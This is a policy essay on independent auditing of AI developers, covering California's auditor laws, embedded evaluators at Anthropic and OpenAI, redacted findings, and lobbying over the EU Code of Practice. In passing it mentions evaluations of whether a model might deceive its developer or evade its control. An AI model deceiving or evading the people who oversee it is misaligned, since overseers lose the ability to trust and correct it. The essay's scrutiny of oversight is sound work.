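The law also gives audits some weight in lawsuits over harm from AI systems, where "the fact that an audit has been performed" to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. That wording doesn't mention the audit's result. A plaintiff could still show the jury a bad result, but a company with a mediocre one might present the audit as proof that it took care. Edelman's work suggests that some judges would accept the audit as a good sign without reading it closely.

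Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it. An earlier version included a commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether its standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". The commission has since been removed, but the question still applies. If California later makes independent testing compulsory, as Newsom's advisers recommended in November, a credential that began as optional would probably become a requirement for entering the testing business.

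CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company uses to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. Some accountants are exempt from parts of the law because another state board already regulates them.

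Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version barred this for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

The register probably won't cover everyone who judges AI companies. For example, an evaluator who studies whether a model might deceive its developer is assessing risk, and that work may not count as an audit if no state law is at issue.

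### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Pollution control provides good evidence on this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment there. Some plants kept the usual arrangement, while others were randomly assigned an auditor who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone else might repeat the measurements.

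Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the new source of money.

California's ban on fees that depend on the result deals with only part of the problem. Developers can still choose their verifiers, so a verifier known to be strict may get fewer customers. Emissions are also easier to re-measure than the chance that a model will evade its developer's control.

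According to the committee's analysis, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework recommended government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Most outside testing used to take place shortly before a company released a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring has gaps. Apollo Research would benefit from wider access, but its argument is convincing, and several recent incidents took place during testing.

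In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and pointed to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started work. OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms for two of the evaluators.

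| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for six staff | A handful of models, plus selected evaluations and records |
| Can the company stop a report? | No | No, but it sees the report first |
| What can the company remove? | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator say that removals affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes |
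| Findings about models the company has not released | METR has published conclusions about internal research | Transluce can't publish them |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can take disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

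Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

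Anthropic gives METR better terms than its other evaluators, which have less access and fewer rights to publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. One of the other evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, is also a business partner of Anthropic and agreed in 2025 to train about 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it profits from selling services built on the models.

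METR's first major report under the new openness shows the limits of the right to publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep other developers from learning things that would speed up their work. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

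Readers therefore got a verdict they couldn't check. That is still much better than having only the company's account, as a dispute over one number shows. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

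Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. But if a safety framework required stronger safeguards once AI had doubled the speed of research, whoever chose between "not yet two" and "roughly two" would be deciding whether the rule applied. Without an outsider present, the public would have had only the first description.

### Who can dismiss an evaluator?

Amodei's comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had over it. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre shared with some of those companies' staff. The legal rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these METR staff.

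Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, which address the worry about a veto but not the one about dismissal. Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, and METR could publicize it. METR also reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing access to one company would not force it to close.

When testing is voluntary, a company can refuse even a government. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models with the company's voluntary cooperation. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has some reason to keep that company happy, even if it never consciously changes a finding.

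### Who wrote the EU Code of Practice?

The EU tried to separate the writers of its Code from the companies that would sign it. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, other businesses, academics and civil society groups, joined the process when it began in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts before the final text.

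Developers of the most capable models had better access than most other participants, including their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2025) argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that other groups were largely limited to written comments and voting on questions through an online tool.

The third draft also moved in the companies' favour on a disputed point. The second draft had required every signer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, among others. In the third, the chairs cut the compulsory list to the four risks that remain in the final Code and made others, including some risks to fundamental rights, optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected.

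The timing is consistent with the lobbying explanation but doesn't prove it. Many of the experts were most worried about catastrophic risks and may have wanted a shorter list themselves. Developers also didn't get everything they asked for. The final Code still requires signers to use outside evaluators in most cases, and Meta, which objected to it, refused to sign. In April 2025 the US government pressed the EU to drop the Code, without success.

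The separate workshops can also be defended, since the chairs were writing rules on model testing and needed to learn from the people who run the tests what companies could measure. But they could have held similar meetings with independent evaluators or civil society groups. Even an honest interpreter who hears mainly from one side may adopt that side's idea of what is reasonable.

### People who move between the roles

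The same few hundred people write the rules, study them and work for the companies. The Carnegie report on implementing S.B. 53 discloses such ties among its contributors. Some left for California's emergency office, Anthropic or OpenAI, two for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. Another works at Transluce. Marta Ziosi, one of the writers, was also a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU Code's rules on assessing risk.

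Ideas move in the same way. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments should license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services. S.B. 813 is close to a voluntary version of that proposal. According to the Governor of California's office, Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the state's November recommendations.

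None of these moves implies misconduct, and the Carnegie report's contributors disclosed theirs. A state office will probably read incident reports better if it hires someone who has spent months studying them. But people in so close a group may not notice assumptions that a trade unionist or a hospital manager would question. A waiting period before a regulator or auditor can join a company would help with the narrower worry that someone might go easy on a future employer. OpenAI's rules for embedded evaluators include a section on waiting periods, while California removed the waiting period from A.B. 1405.

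### Should companies interpret their own rules?

The argument for letting companies interpret their own rules, which also underlies S.B. 53, is that they have most of the expertise. An outsider with a checklist could make a company spend weeks on a harmless model and then fail to notice a dangerous one. Even with deep access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

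The argument against letting companies interpret the frameworks they adopt is that they will read doubtful cases in their own favour, often without meaning to. Textbook publishers knew their books better than anyone and still called many of them aligned when reviewers disagreed. The employers Edelman studied came to believe that having a complaint procedure was the same as treating people fairly. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was true, but it also sounded less alarming than the other reading.

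Companies' expertise is a reason to make them explain their evidence, but a weak reason to give them the final say on what a framework means. Teachers could contradict publishers in 2015 because anyone could buy a textbook and compare it with the standards. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased AI model, so the quality of any outside assessment depends on what the company lets the assessor see and say. The terms of access therefore matter at least as much as the framework's wording.

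Legislators could give evaluators a legal right of access to AI developers, as the SAFE AI Act would do for government staff. A company couldn't then dismiss an evaluator it disliked, and government evaluators could keep secrets that a nonprofit couldn't put in a public report. But a public evaluator depends on politicians for its budget and mission, as the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute showed. A sensible compromise would give a right of access to both government evaluators and independent ones paid from a common fund, so that neither a company nor an administration could silence every critic at once. Under current law, California will credential verifiers, but developers won't have to let them in.
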